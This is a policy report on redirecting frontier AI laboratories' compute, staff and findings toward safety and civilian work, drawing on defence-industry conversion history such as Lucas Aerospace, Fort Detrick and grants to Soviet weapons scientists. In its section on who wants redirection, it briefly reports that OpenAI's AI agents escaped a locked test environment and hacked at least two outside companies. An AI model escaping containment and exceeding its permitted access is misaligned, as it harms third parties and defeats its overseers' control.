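# Redirecting Frontier AI Development Toward Civilian and Safety Uses

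## What redirecting frontier AI would mean

Redirecting frontier AI means shifting to other work some of the resources that a few companies use to build AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In 2026 these companies, called frontier laboratories, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in the United States, and several Chinese developers are not far behind. Their business is building stronger models and selling access to them. Supporters of redirection want part of that effort to go to AI safety, defence against AI-aided attacks, scientific research, public services, or wider use of existing AI.

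Redirection is closely tied to a debate about pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance without stopping AI development. Redirection concerns what the people and machines freed by a slowdown do next, but pacing and redirection can each happen without the other. For example, a laboratory could delay its next model and rent out the idle chips, or it could move fifty researchers to safety work and hire fifty replacements.

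### What a laboratory holds

A laboratory's biggest expense is compute, the computing power it needs to train, test and run its models. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and disclosed its finances in October 2026 when it filed to sell shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at $8.95 billion between January and June 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion of the same months in 2025. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts its long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute, at $900.9 billion, about half of it due through 2030. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion. Anthropic rents capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others, and many parts of its contracts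 require payment whether or not it uses the machines, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. A laboratory can therefore switch its chips to other work far more easily than it can give them up.

Frontier AI employs fewer people than the money involved suggests. Anthropic's revenue over twelve months was $6.6 million per employee, which implies a workforce of a little over 5,000. The people who can plan a large training run, or tell a promising experiment from a dead end, must be a small part of that workforce.

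Model weights are the numbers that encode what a trained model can do. Anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating the training, and nobody can recall a copy once others have it. Some developers publish weights for anyone to download. The frontier laboratories guard the weights of their best models, and Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters of machines to make theft harder, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

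Laboratories also have unpublished findings, such as training methods, failed experiments, test results and records of how models misbehave. Outsiders see these when a laboratory decides to share them. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI released measurements of how heavily its researchers rely on AI and said this kind of disclosure should eventually be mandatory, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Researchers also remember findings, so when a laboratory moves a researcher, some of its findings move too.

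### What the resources do now

The most familiar use is training the next, stronger model. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large amount of data, takes the most money and time.

A second use, automated AI research, has grown quickly. AI models do the research and engineering that produces better AI models. According to OpenAI's September figures, its research organisation used 3.1 days of machine work for every day of human work. By mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI models a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000 worth. At Anthropic, Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. It is unclear whether any of this has sped up AI progress. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, noted in August 2026 that Anthropic's own benchmarking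 put its latest models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI, an independent research group, had found no recent acceleration.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as making this automation the core of its business plan and warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, the activity that advocates of pacing most want to restrain is also the one a laboratory would lose most by restraining alone.

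Revenue comes from selling services. Nearly 12,000 organisations each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, many of them to write software and handle office work.

Military and intelligence work appears to bring in much less money, though few public figures are available. In October 2026, AP quoted a venture-capital analyst who put the US defence budget at $1 trillion, with $13.5 billion of it for autonomous systems and AI. That $13.5 billion, much of which presumably goes to makers of drones and other hardware, is less than half of what Anthropic alone earned in nine months. The work has more political weight than these sums suggest. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, a second-hand account that relies partly on Axios, the Defense Department cut its use of Claude in early 2026 and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and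 within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks.

### What "civilian" and "safety-oriented" mean here

Most customers of frontier AI laboratories are already civilians, so a laboratory that gave up every military contract would go on doing roughly what it does today. By contrast, a tank factory that switched to civilian work would have to make a different product.

This report therefore calls a use civilian if it brings a public benefit that the market, or the race between laboratories, undersupplies, which is a narrower meaning than "not military". A coding assistant for a bank doesn't qualify, because the bank will gladly pay for it. Finding and repairing flaws in open-source code does, because many systems run on such code and few of their owners would pay to check it. Fist and Khan give this example in their shorter version of the Institute for Progress's analysis,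 along with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Some work that a defence ministry might run, such as protecting hospitals from cyberattack, also qualifies.

Diffusion, the spread of existing AI capabilities into ordinary use across the economy and public services, is hard to classify. Laboratories already sell as much access as they can, so a plan that counts more sales as redirection will credit them for business as usual. Diffusion counts as redirection when it reaches organizations that the market doesn't serve, such as a rural clinic or a town council that could use the technology well but has neither the budget nor the staff to adopt it.

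"Safety-oriented" covers two kinds of work. One makes the models themselves safer, through research on alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) and tools for monitoring and restraining models. The other builds resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm such as AI-aided cyberattacks or engineered disease. Much of this work would happen anyway, because a model that follows instructions reliably is a better product, and securing a model's weights protects a trade secret as well as the public. Much of it is also dual use, meaning that it serves both peaceful and harmful ends. For example, a model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Redirection matters for its additionality, the part of the effort that would not have happened otherwise, which can't be determined from how a team or budget line is labeled.

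### How concentrated and how secret the capability is

Few companies have frontier models, but none has a long lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Redirecting one company would leave several others that could catch up within a year.

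Control can be narrower still inside a laboratory. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven co-founders jointly hold a share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and Mint adds that four of the seven can decide any ordinary issue. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. Anthropic's stated reason for this arrangement is that concentrating control and capital in fewer hands reduces AI's risks. A handful of people could therefore order a redirection, or reverse one, quickly. Anthropic also has few suppliers. Amazon and Google invest in it, and together with Microsoft they sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it.

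Fist and Khan write that AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. David Robinson, who until recently helped lead safety work at OpenAI, told AP that the time between model generations is now "measured in weeks". If both are right, a laboratory may at times be using a model a full generation ahead of any publicly available model. Government restrictions can widen the gap. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI split GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers after US officials assessed its capabilities.

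The capability gap between a company's internal models and those it has released depends on how long release is delayed and how fast models improve in the meantime. A three-month delay creates a large gap only when progress is fast. The Institute for Progress lists concentration of power among the risks of automated AI research for this reason, because a company far ahead of what the public can use could gain large advantages in cyber operations, persuasion or economic power. Its analysts call the worry speculative, and there is no published evidence so far that a laboratory has used its internal lead this way.

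### Who wants redirection and who does not

The best-known appeal came from the laboratories' employees, who published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026. The signers argue that leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that this could make AI too capable for anyone to understand or control, and that society may need more time. They add that no company or country under competitive pressure will readily slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By the next day 1,171 people had signed, and Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later gave the count as 1,324. The signers include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

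The statement's signers want the ability to slow AI down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the text does not demand a stop or a pause, although Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported it for CNN as a call to slow AI down. Some signers go further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government steps in.

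The statement offers little evidence, as the Institute for Progress complained, and even less detail on redirection. Its signers list uses for the extra time (emerging risks, security measures, oversight) but don't propose that any company move chips or researchers to that work. The following month, the Institute published its own plan for reallocating compute and talent, which filled part of this gap.

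The timing helped the signers, because a week earlier OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said the industry might have to pace development so that society could "harden" around new capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic issued statements supporting the letter's aims, and Meta declined to comment. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

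Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but wants legislation that includes speed limits on AI that improves itself. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not pace itself on its own. The delay is a small but real counterexample, because six weeks is a sizeable part of a lead of a few months.

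In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on AI laboratories to agree immediately on a common pacing framework. President Trump, by contrast, rejected calls for guardrails, warned voters not to "kill the Golden Goose", and in September had the leading companies sign a 308-word voluntary safety accord. AP reported that venture investors in San Francisco were delighted with this hands-off approach, which they expected to raise profits in AI-powered defence and security. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, also opposes a slowdown.

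Other critics distrust the laboratories' motives. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of "regulatory capture", or seeking rules that would protect it from competitors, according to the Chinese version of the UA.News article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Others think pacing is far too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown, longer than any American lead over China, and so calls for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal. On that view, moving some staff and chips to safety work while the race continues would not provide nearly enough time.

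### Four levers

Anyone who wants to redirect these resources has four tools: planning, licensing, government direction and payment. Planning means working out in advance where teams, chips and models would go, so that a laboratory is prepared for a slowdown. Licensing attaches conditions to the technology: a government can forbid training or release without its permission, a laboratory can set the terms on which approved users get a restricted model, and a law can require an owner to let others use an invention for a fee. Government direction covers the orders, contracts and public programmes through which a state uses the technology for its own ends. Payment compensates a laboratory and its investors for what they forgo. In Anthropic's case, the amount to cover starts with $900.9 billion of commitments, many of them payable regardless of what the chips are used for.

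## Conversion planning in the defence industry

Arms makers, their workers and their governments were planning redirection decades before AI laboratories existed. They called it conversion, meaning the planned shift of a plant, laboratory or stock of material from military or secret use to civilian use. Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, produced the best-known blueprint. He argued from the 1960s onward that American arms plants needed other products to make before the country could safely cut its military budget.

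### Melman's blueprint

Melman wanted every large defence plant to have an alternative-use committee. Managers, workers and local residents would study the plant's skills and machines and plan civilian products. The government would warn the plant well before it cut a contract, so that the committee could carry out its plan in time. Engineers and managers would retrain, because contracts that reimbursed their costs had given them little practice in making things cheaply. Workers would receive an income during the changeover.

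The scheme depended on planning before layoffs began, because a firm may need years to design a product, find buyers and retool, and by then the people it has laid off will have gone elsewhere. Melman also wanted the committees to be compulsory, since managers with plenty of orders have little reason to plan for losing them.

Congress never made alternative-use committees mandatory. In *Converting the Cold War Economy*, Markusen and Hill (1992) counted four major conversion bills stuck in committee, at least two of which provided for alternative-use committees. Markusen and Hill wanted the government to require alternative-use planning from any firm that took a military contract.

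Supporters of planning often point to the end of the Second World War. American officials began preparing in 1943, and the economist Kenneth Boulding, whom Markusen and Hill quote, calculated that 30% of national output moved from war industry to civilian uses in a single year while unemployment stayed at or below 3%. However, households had wartime savings to spend, and many of the firms could return to civilian goods they had made before the war, which a plant that had only ever made missiles could not do.

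### The Lucas Aerospace plan

The most famous attempt by workers to plan a conversion took place at Lucas Aerospace in Britain, without any law to support it. The company made fuel systems and electrical equipment for aircraft, and about half of its output was military. *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry* (McLoughlin, 2017) reconstructs the attempt from government files and letters between workers, ministers and unions. Lucas Aerospace laid off about 5,000 people between 1970 and 1975, after a wave of government-encouraged mergers and the collapse of Rolls-Royce, one of its customers. More redundancies looked likely because the Labour government elected in 1974 had promised to cut defence spending.

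Shop stewards, the union representatives whom workers elect in each factory, had been meeting across the company's sites since 1969. They set up a "combine committee" because the workforce belonged to a dozen unions and management could deal with each one separately. In November 1974 a delegation asked Tony Benn, the industry secretary, about nationalising the company, which he lacked the power to do. Phil Asquith, one of the participants whose interviews Thorne draws on in *Shaping digital futures in work and society*, recalled Benn telling the stewards to audit their skills, plants and machine tools and then think about what else they could make.

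The stewards used a company-wide questionnaire to find out what each plant was technically able to do and what its workers would like to make instead. The committee had also written to 180 academics for ideas, and three replied. The workforce came up with about 150 products, which the stewards sorted into six groups. They wanted products that used little energy, production methods that kept people in work, and jobs that left room for workers to use their own judgement.

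The proposals included kidney dialysis machines, a vehicle for children with spina bifida, a bus that could also run on rails, and a heat pump. John Routley, an electrician at the Birmingham plant, said the ideas came from problems workers saw around them, such as relatives who couldn't heat their homes or villages without a bus service.

The committee presented its plan, about 200 pages long, at a press conference in January 1976. Management rejected it about three months later, writing that recent defence cuts had barely affected the company and that aircraft, including military ones, were already socially useful. Managers had reason to be confident because they expected about £200 million of military orders over the following decade, and the government's defence review forecast the loss of only 4% of aerospace jobs over five years. They also refused to recognise the committee and referred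 the plan to local consultation with the unions, where nobody could consider a plan for the whole company.

The stewards then appealed to the government. Benn had moved to the energy department, and the ministers now responsible for industry told the stewards to go through established union channels. One of those ministers, Les Huckfield, explained why in a May 1977 paper, which McLoughlin found in a union archive. He thought a large move from military to civilian production would take about five years and that a firm would need heavy investment to win a new market. He also argued that new jobs at Lucas shouldn't put people out of work at companies already serving that market. In later comments he added that Britain's arms exports, worth about £850 million a year, depended on its own forces buying the same equipment.

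The Confederation of Shipbuilding and Engineering Unions decided in April 1978 that its constitution had no provision for recognising combine committees. Management, ministers and union leaders had each referred the plan to someone else, and none of them had to judge its products individually.

Only the heat pump got much further. Engineers at the Burnley plant built one with money from the company and the Department of Energy. Managers had at first called it commercially unviable, although they had seen a forecast that the European market for heat pumps would reach nearly £1 billion by 1985.

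Thorne counts the plan as a partial success in saving jobs, since only 100 of the 2,000 redundancies that management proposed in 1977 went ahead. The plan may have helped, but Lucas workers were also well organised and willing to strike, so it's hard to say how much difference it made. McLoughlin concludes that the committee failed to achieve its objectives, partly because it ignored how successful Lucas was as a military contractor and never worked out where it would find a market for the new goods. The stewards mostly expected the state to buy them. Grahame Thompson, reviewing a book about the plan in Marxism Today, thought that 150 products were far too many and that a working prototype didn't prove a product would make money. Both points are fair, although Lucas never put most of the products on sale, so nobody found out which would have sold.

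### The American attempt after the Cold War

The United States faced the problem on a much larger scale when the Cold War ended. Markusen and Hill estimated that up to 2.5 million people on military bases, in defence offices and in arms plants could lose their jobs. Congress set aside $200 million for conversion in 1990 and $1 billion in 1992, but the Defense Department was slow to spend it. By March 1992 it had released $50 million for retraining, and state programmes had received $6 million of that. Workers qualified only after they had lost their jobs, the reverse of what Melman had proposed.

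*Defense Conversion* (1993), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, examined what could become of military research. It noted that defence still took 60% of the government's research and development money. The three laboratories that designed nuclear weapons together spent $3.4 billion a year and employed more than 24,000 people. Companies were keen to share projects with them, and each call for joint proposals drew many times more proposals than the government could fund, but disputes over matters such as intellectual property delayed the agreements.

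The agency thought that, in the long run, the best justification for keeping the laboratories would be missions that served the public. It examined energy-efficient transport as an example and found that neither clean cars nor fast trains would create enough jobs, at the right time and in the right places, to replace the hundreds of thousands that defence was losing. It also pointed out that no federal agency had both the responsibility and the authority to coordinate such missions.

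The Clinton administration's main effort was the Technology Reinvestment Project, which began in 1993. It funded dual-use research, meant to produce technology with both commercial and military uses. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Technology Reinvestment Project* (1993), Congress gave the Defense Department $927 million for dual-use research that year. About $481 million of it went to the project's first competition. The General Accounting Office counted 2,800 proposals for that competition, with requests totaling $8 billion.

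Jay Stowsky's 1997 article *The Dual-Use Dilemma*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes the rules. Companies had to apply in teams, pay at least half of a project's cost, and show that the technology could survive commercially within five years without more federal money. Partners ended up contributing $1.33 for every federal dollar, and awards averaged about $5.8 million. California set aside more than $50 million to help its applicants cover their share, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office.

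The project awarded nearly $1 billion in three rounds. According to SSTI, an American organisation that follows technology policy, a Defense Department review of 112 technology projects found the overall project beneficial. But the department was judging its own programme, and the Potomac Institute warned that its own statistics on the project couldn't measure success or failure.

One small project shows the tension between the programme's civilian and military aims. Hi-Shear Technology, which made pyrotechnic devices for spacecraft and weapons, won support to develop tools for freeing people from crashed cars. Cooper (1995), in *Technology Reinvestment Project*, told a Senate subcommittee that the firm had developed two metal cutters and was selling them, but had decided that one tool would work without pyrotechnics. The Pentagon's research agency cut the project's funding by $254,000 because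 its military purpose was to keep pyrotechnics experts in work. Cooper's colleagues examined eleven randomly chosen projects and found that six served a military need directly and five indirectly.

Congress wanted more of the first kind. In September 1994 it gave the armed services a place on the council that ran the competitions, and in April 1995 it required them to hold a majority on the selection panels. The Pentagon closed the project at the end of fiscal 1996 and started a successor aimed more clearly at military needs. Laser Focus World's *Dual-use technology is still big business* explained that each service now had to pay a quarter of the cost of the projects it sponsored. A service therefore had little reason to back anything it didn't want for itself.

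Stowsky blames the project's reliance on the defence budget, which meant that its managers had to justify each award by its value to defence. The easiest argument was that industry would never do the work unaided, which pushed them towards features that only soldiers needed. If they chose work with good commercial prospects, critics could say that companies would have paid for it anyway. Many recipients said unprompted that the grant had only sped up an investment they were already planning.

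President Clinton made things worse by calling the project "Operation Restore Jobs". The officials who designed it had never meant it as a jobs programme, and unions and peace groups lost interest when few jobs appeared. The government also had no plan to buy the civilian products. By contrast, the Pentagon and NASA had promised to buy early integrated circuits at premium prices, and a commercial industry grew from that demand.

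### Soviet, Russian and Chinese conversion

Communist governments could order their arms plants to switch to civilian production. Soviet defence ministries already made televisions, refrigerators and other civilian goods, which accounted for roughly 40% of their output in the late 1980s. Mikhail Gorbachev announced large military cuts in December 1988, and his planners aimed to raise the civilian share to about 60% by 1995. Ministries often assigned products to plants with little regard for cost or whether the plants had suitable machines.

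The Soviet Union then broke up, and in 1992 Russia cut its weapons orders by about two thirds. The civilian share of output rose, by most estimates past the planned level, but mainly because military output collapsed. Civilian output fell too, as households grew poorer and those with money bought imports. Many of the most capable engineers left.

China's arms industry made few civilian goods when Deng Xiaoping's reforms began in 1978. Official figures put their share of its output at about 8% at the end of the 1970s and around three quarters by the mid-1990s. Arms plants began making motorcycles, minivans and household appliances, and Changhong, which had made military radar in Sichuan, became one of the country's largest television manufacturers. Military orders fell, but the economy was growing by nearly 10% a year, consumers wanted goods that were still scarce, and plants could keep some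 of their earnings.

Many Chinese plants that the government had hidden in remote mountains for fear of war lost money for years, and making motorcycles required few of a missile engineer's skills. Still, Chinese plants increased their civilian output, while Russian plants mostly lost military work. The civilian share of output alone would not show this difference.

### Plants, firms, workers and regions

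Conversion can mean changing what one plant makes, moving a company into new markets, finding new jobs for its workers or rebuilding a local economy. Markusen and Hill reviewed American experience with all four. On their evidence, results tended to be better when planners tried to preserve less of the old organisation.

Plant conversion, which Melman and the Lucas stewards wanted, has the weakest record. In the 1980s coalitions of workers, local activists and sometimes middle managers tried it at half a dozen American sites, including the Quincy shipyards near Boston and the McDonnell Douglas aircraft plant in Long Beach. None of these efforts did as well as its supporters had hoped. The coalitions were short of money and marketing advice, and top managers were often sceptical or openly hostile.

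Some companies did diversify. Raytheon developed microwave cooking technology, and Kaman, an aerospace firm, began making guitars. In the 1980s, big contractors more commonly used their military profits to buy unrelated businesses, which may have pleased shareholders but gave workers at closing arms plants no new jobs. Even when a plant switched to civilian products, it could have too little work for most of its employees. Boeing's Vertol works in Philadelphia employed 13,000 people at the height of the Vietnam War, and its later mass-transit business employed 550.

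Helping workers directly was cheap. A federal programme in the early 1970s helped 34,000 engineers and scientists find new jobs at a cost of $28 million, or a little over $800 each. But it reached only a small percentage of those who had lost their jobs and did nothing for machinists.

Regional redevelopment has the best figures. Over three decades, the Pentagon's Office of Economic Adjustment helped more than 100 communities that were losing a military base, and documented 158,104 new jobs against 93,424 civilian jobs lost. The office was counting its own successes, some of those jobs would have come anyway, and many must have gone to newcomers. But a base has advantages over an arms plant. It leaves land and buildings that almost any employer can use. Once the government has decided to close the base, the town also has good reason to look for other employers, whereas the owner of an arms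 plant can lay people off and wait for the next military boom.

### How far the parallel holds

Unlike defence firms in the 1990s, which faced falling demand from one dominant buyer, AI laboratories in 2026 face rising demand from many. Melman's committees were to draw up conversion plans in advance, to be put into effect on notice of a contract cut. No single customer could trigger such a plan at a frontier laboratory, because if one stopped buying, the laboratory could sell the capacity to another. A legal limit on training new models would be closer to a cancelled contract, but the laboratory could still use its chips to sell access to its existing models. Income support would hardly matter either, because researchers who can plan a large training run would have other offers within days.

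Lucas resembles a frontier AI laboratory more closely than the American plants of the 1990s do. Its managers rejected the workers' plan while they still expected plenty of military work, and a laboratory's managers have even more business to lose. However, laboratory employees have more bargaining power than the Lucas workers had, because a rival would gladly hire them.

The work of AI laboratories should be easier to change than that of arms manufacturers. Chips that train models can also run safety tests, with far less retooling than an aircraft factory would need to make dialysis machines. Laboratories also know how to sell to civilians, which many defence contractors had to learn. But for that reason, China's success in converting its arms plants is a poor guide. Consumer demand drew those plants into civilian production, while it draws AI laboratories towards products they would sell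 anyway. Redirecting the laboratories therefore requires someone to fund the work that ordinary customers won't pay for.

Some lessons survive these differences. Before a laboratory or government starts moving resources, it should be able to tick off the following:

1. Someone has promised to pay for the new work for several years. The Lucas stewards had 150 products and no buyer.
2. The people who control the budget have agreed to the plan, or a law binds them to it. Employees can write a good plan, but at Lucas they couldn't make anyone carry it out.
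3. The laboratory has listed the people, machines and skills it could move, and has settled in advance what event will set the plan going.
4. The plan covers a few projects, each with a known user.
5. The money comes from a body whose main job is the civilian or safety goal. The Technology Reinvestment Project depended on the defence budget, and Congress pulled it back towards defence.
6. Someone has recorded what the laboratory was already doing and planning, in amounts as well as shares. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure nearly quadrupled in a year, so it could have doubled the part that went to safety research and still seen that part's share fall by almost half.

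## Turning secret weapons programmes to civilian use

A frontier laboratory's most valuable holdings are its model weights, its unpublished findings and the few people who understand both. Secret weapons programmes have closer equivalents to these than aircraft factories do. Between 1969 and 2013 the US government handed a germ-warfare laboratory to cancer researchers, helped pay former Soviet weapons scientists for peaceful work, arranged for uranium from Russian warheads to fuel American power stations, and declassified a technique for sharpening telescope images. Some of these changes would have been much easier to undo than others, which matters a great deal for AI.

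### Fort Detrick's laboratories

President Nixon ended American research on offensive biological weapons in November 1969. This left the Army with a huge laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, whose staff knew how to handle dangerous organisms safely. The laboratory had gas-tight cabinets, animal houses, plants for growing viruses in bulk and a sealed million-litre sphere for studying airborne germs. Two panels of scientists reportedly concluded that the government should preserve and use it.

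The Army then spent almost two years looking for someone to take it. *Problems Associated With Converting Defense Research Facilities To Meet Different Needs* (1972), by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO, since renamed the Government Accountability Office), tracked the search and explains what went wrong. The Army estimated that replacing the site would cost about $190 million. It hoped that the National Institutes of Health would take most of the site, and in June 1970 the Defense Department believed it had a deal with the institutes' parent, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. But the health department had no firm plan for the laboratories, so late in 1970 legislators dropped a proposed $15 million for the conversion to give the department time to write one.

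Nobody wanted to take charge of the site either, since keeping it open would take about 300 support staff and $6 million. Health officials also disliked the idea of sharing it with military researchers. They discussed a new name and a separate access road, and the Army agreed to stop classified research there from July 1971.

The biological programme's civilian staff fell from 1,792 when Nixon made his decision to 975 in April 1971 and 570 that December. Only 147 of those 570 worked in research, and the rest ran the base. Most of the scientists had already left by October 1971, when Nixon flew in to announce that Fort Detrick would become a cancer research centre. In his *Remarks Announcing the Conversion of Fort Detrick*, he praised scientists who had moved from weapons of war to saving life, and he invited colleagues from every country, including the Soviet Union, to visit a site that had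 recently required a top-secret clearance.

The National Cancer Institute therefore received mainly property, 68 acres and 67 buildings. A contractor, Litton Bionetics, opened the new centre in June 1972, according to DeVine's *Frederick National Laboratory Celebrates 40 Years*. The Cancer Letter's *Frederick Center Should Have Top Scientist As Director* reports that an advisory committee reviewed the centre within a few years and found that it did its assigned work reasonably well. That work, done on a $10 million contract, included growing 150 litres of virus a week. But the centre was a supplier to other people's research, far from the world-leading institution Nixon had wanted. The committee blamed a lack of scientific leadership and worried that a contract renewed year by year would put off any scientist good enough to provide it. It recommended giving a fifth of the budget to independent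 investigators.

The centre grew, and about 2,700 people now work on the campus, according to the National Cancer Institute's *About NCI Frederick*. Its national laboratory also studies infectious diseases such as Ebola and COVID-19. The buildings were put to lasting civilian use, but the government lost most of the expertise that had made them so valuable.

The conversion of a smaller germ-warfare complex at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, went much better. The Food and Drug Administration had been planning a centre to test the long-term safety of food and drugs but had no prospect of building one soon. It wrote to the Army in January 1971, held a meeting within two weeks and had a permit to use the site by March. It planned to employ all the scientists and technicians. The FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency were each to provide $4 million for research there in the first year.

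Pine Bluff had only about 300 staff, which helped. But GAO thought the outcome depended largely on whether the new user had a firm plan, and two other closures it described fit this explanation. The Department of Transportation needed an electronics laboratory just as NASA was giving one up in Boston, and it took over most of the staff. The health department spent two months considering a Navy radiation laboratory in San Francisco and found that many of the employees and much of the equipment had already gone. GAO recommended that a single office match unwanted laboratories with new users, pay to keep a valuable team together while the users finished their plans, and appoint a landlord if nobody volunteered.

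### Grants for Soviet weapons scientists

When the Soviet Union collapsed, most weapons scientists kept their posts but lost much of their income. Russian state funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994. Western governments feared that some scientists would sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea. Igor Domaradskij, who had directed a Soviet bioweapons institute, wrote in his memoirs that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in March 1992 (*Bioweapons from Russia*, Issues in Science and Technology).

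In November 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. Weapons scientists proposed civilian research projects, the centre reviewed them, and its member governments paid for those they approved. A sister centre in Ukraine did the same. By 2001 the United States had provided $227 million for the two centres, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001).

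According to ISTC's *Fact Sheets*, more than 76,000 scientists had received a total of $569.4 million in research grants by December 2017. That is about $7,500 each over more than two decades, so for most of them the money can only have topped up a salary. The programme was also cheap, paying over 11,000 scientists a total of $25.5 million in 2010, less than the price of a single fighter aircraft.

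The best evidence on whether the grants worked comes from a survey by Deborah Ball, a security analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin. They published it as *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005). They questioned 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes and compared those who had received Western grants with those who had not. Half had received one, 12% had applied without success and 38% had never applied. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, which summarises a lecture Ball gave in December 2004, reports that 21% of the scientists would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work. Among grant recipients the figure was 12%, against 25% of the others. (These numbers don't quite fit together, because 12% and 25% of two equal halves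 average less than 19%, but the gap between the groups is large either way.)

There are good reasons to be cautious about the survey's findings. The grants were not assigned at random, so the scientists who won them may already have been better connected and less tempted to leave. Scientists who said they would consider a job abroad might not have taken one. The ministry that ran Russia's nuclear weapons complex refused access to its institutes, so the survey missed many of the people who caused the most worry. The State Department's ISTC programme funded the survey and had an interest in its results.

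Ball and Gerber reported in their conference paper, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, that grants from Russian sources had no such effect. This makes the selection problem less serious, because if the pattern only reflected the sort of scientist who wins grants, it should have appeared with Russian grants too. Perhaps contact with Western colleagues mattered as much as the money.

Even a large average effect might not have been enough. The National Academies warned in a 1996 assessment that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, could do serious damage without emigrating. The centre also began work late, in March 1994, two years after Domaradskij's visit to the Chinese embassy.

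### Who the money reached

The US Energy Department ran a related programme called Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention. It topped up scientists' pay and tried to create permanent private-sector jobs for them, usually with an American company as partner. By 2007 the department claimed to have supported over 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians and created 2,790 jobs.

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) checked these claims. Auditors obtained usable payment records for 97 of the programme's 929 projects. Of the 6,453 people paid on those projects, 3,472, or 54%, claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. They received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million in payments. The participants included 972 people born in 1970 or later, who were at most 21 when the Soviet Union broke up. The department's rules required at least 60% of the people on each project to have Soviet-era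 weapons experience, and 58 of the 97 projects fell short.

The 54% could be too high for the programme as a whole. GAO didn't choose its projects at random, and some scientists may have hidden a weapons background when asked, since Russian officials disliked the question and three American laboratory officials thought that asking it broke Russian law. But the department's controls were weak enough to make the finding believable. It approved a project with 27 named participants that eventually paid 152 people, and GAO found no sign that anyone had checked the people added later. The department's job figures also seemed unreliable. It credited one institute with 350 new jobs, while the institute's officials knew of 160, mostly part-time.

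Some laboratory officials defended paying younger scientists, arguing that weapons knowledge passes from one generation to the next. The argument has some merit, but officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes told the auditors that the money helped them recruit and keep young staff. A programme meant to draw people away from weapons institutes was therefore helping to keep them open.

A sister programme for Russia's closed nuclear cities spent too much of its money in the United States. An earlier GAO audit, also titled *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, found that the programme had spent about $15.9 million by December 2000, some 70% of it in the US.

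After the 2007 audit, the Energy Department had its intelligence office check the lists of participants, and it began phasing out more than 50 low-priority projects. It also removed its targets for scientists and jobs from its budget request, as GAO later noted. The only remaining performance measure was how much other parties contributed per dollar of US government money, which helps control costs but doesn't measure whether any scientist had given up weapons work. Anyone trying to measure additionality in AI will also be tempted to use whatever is easiest to count.

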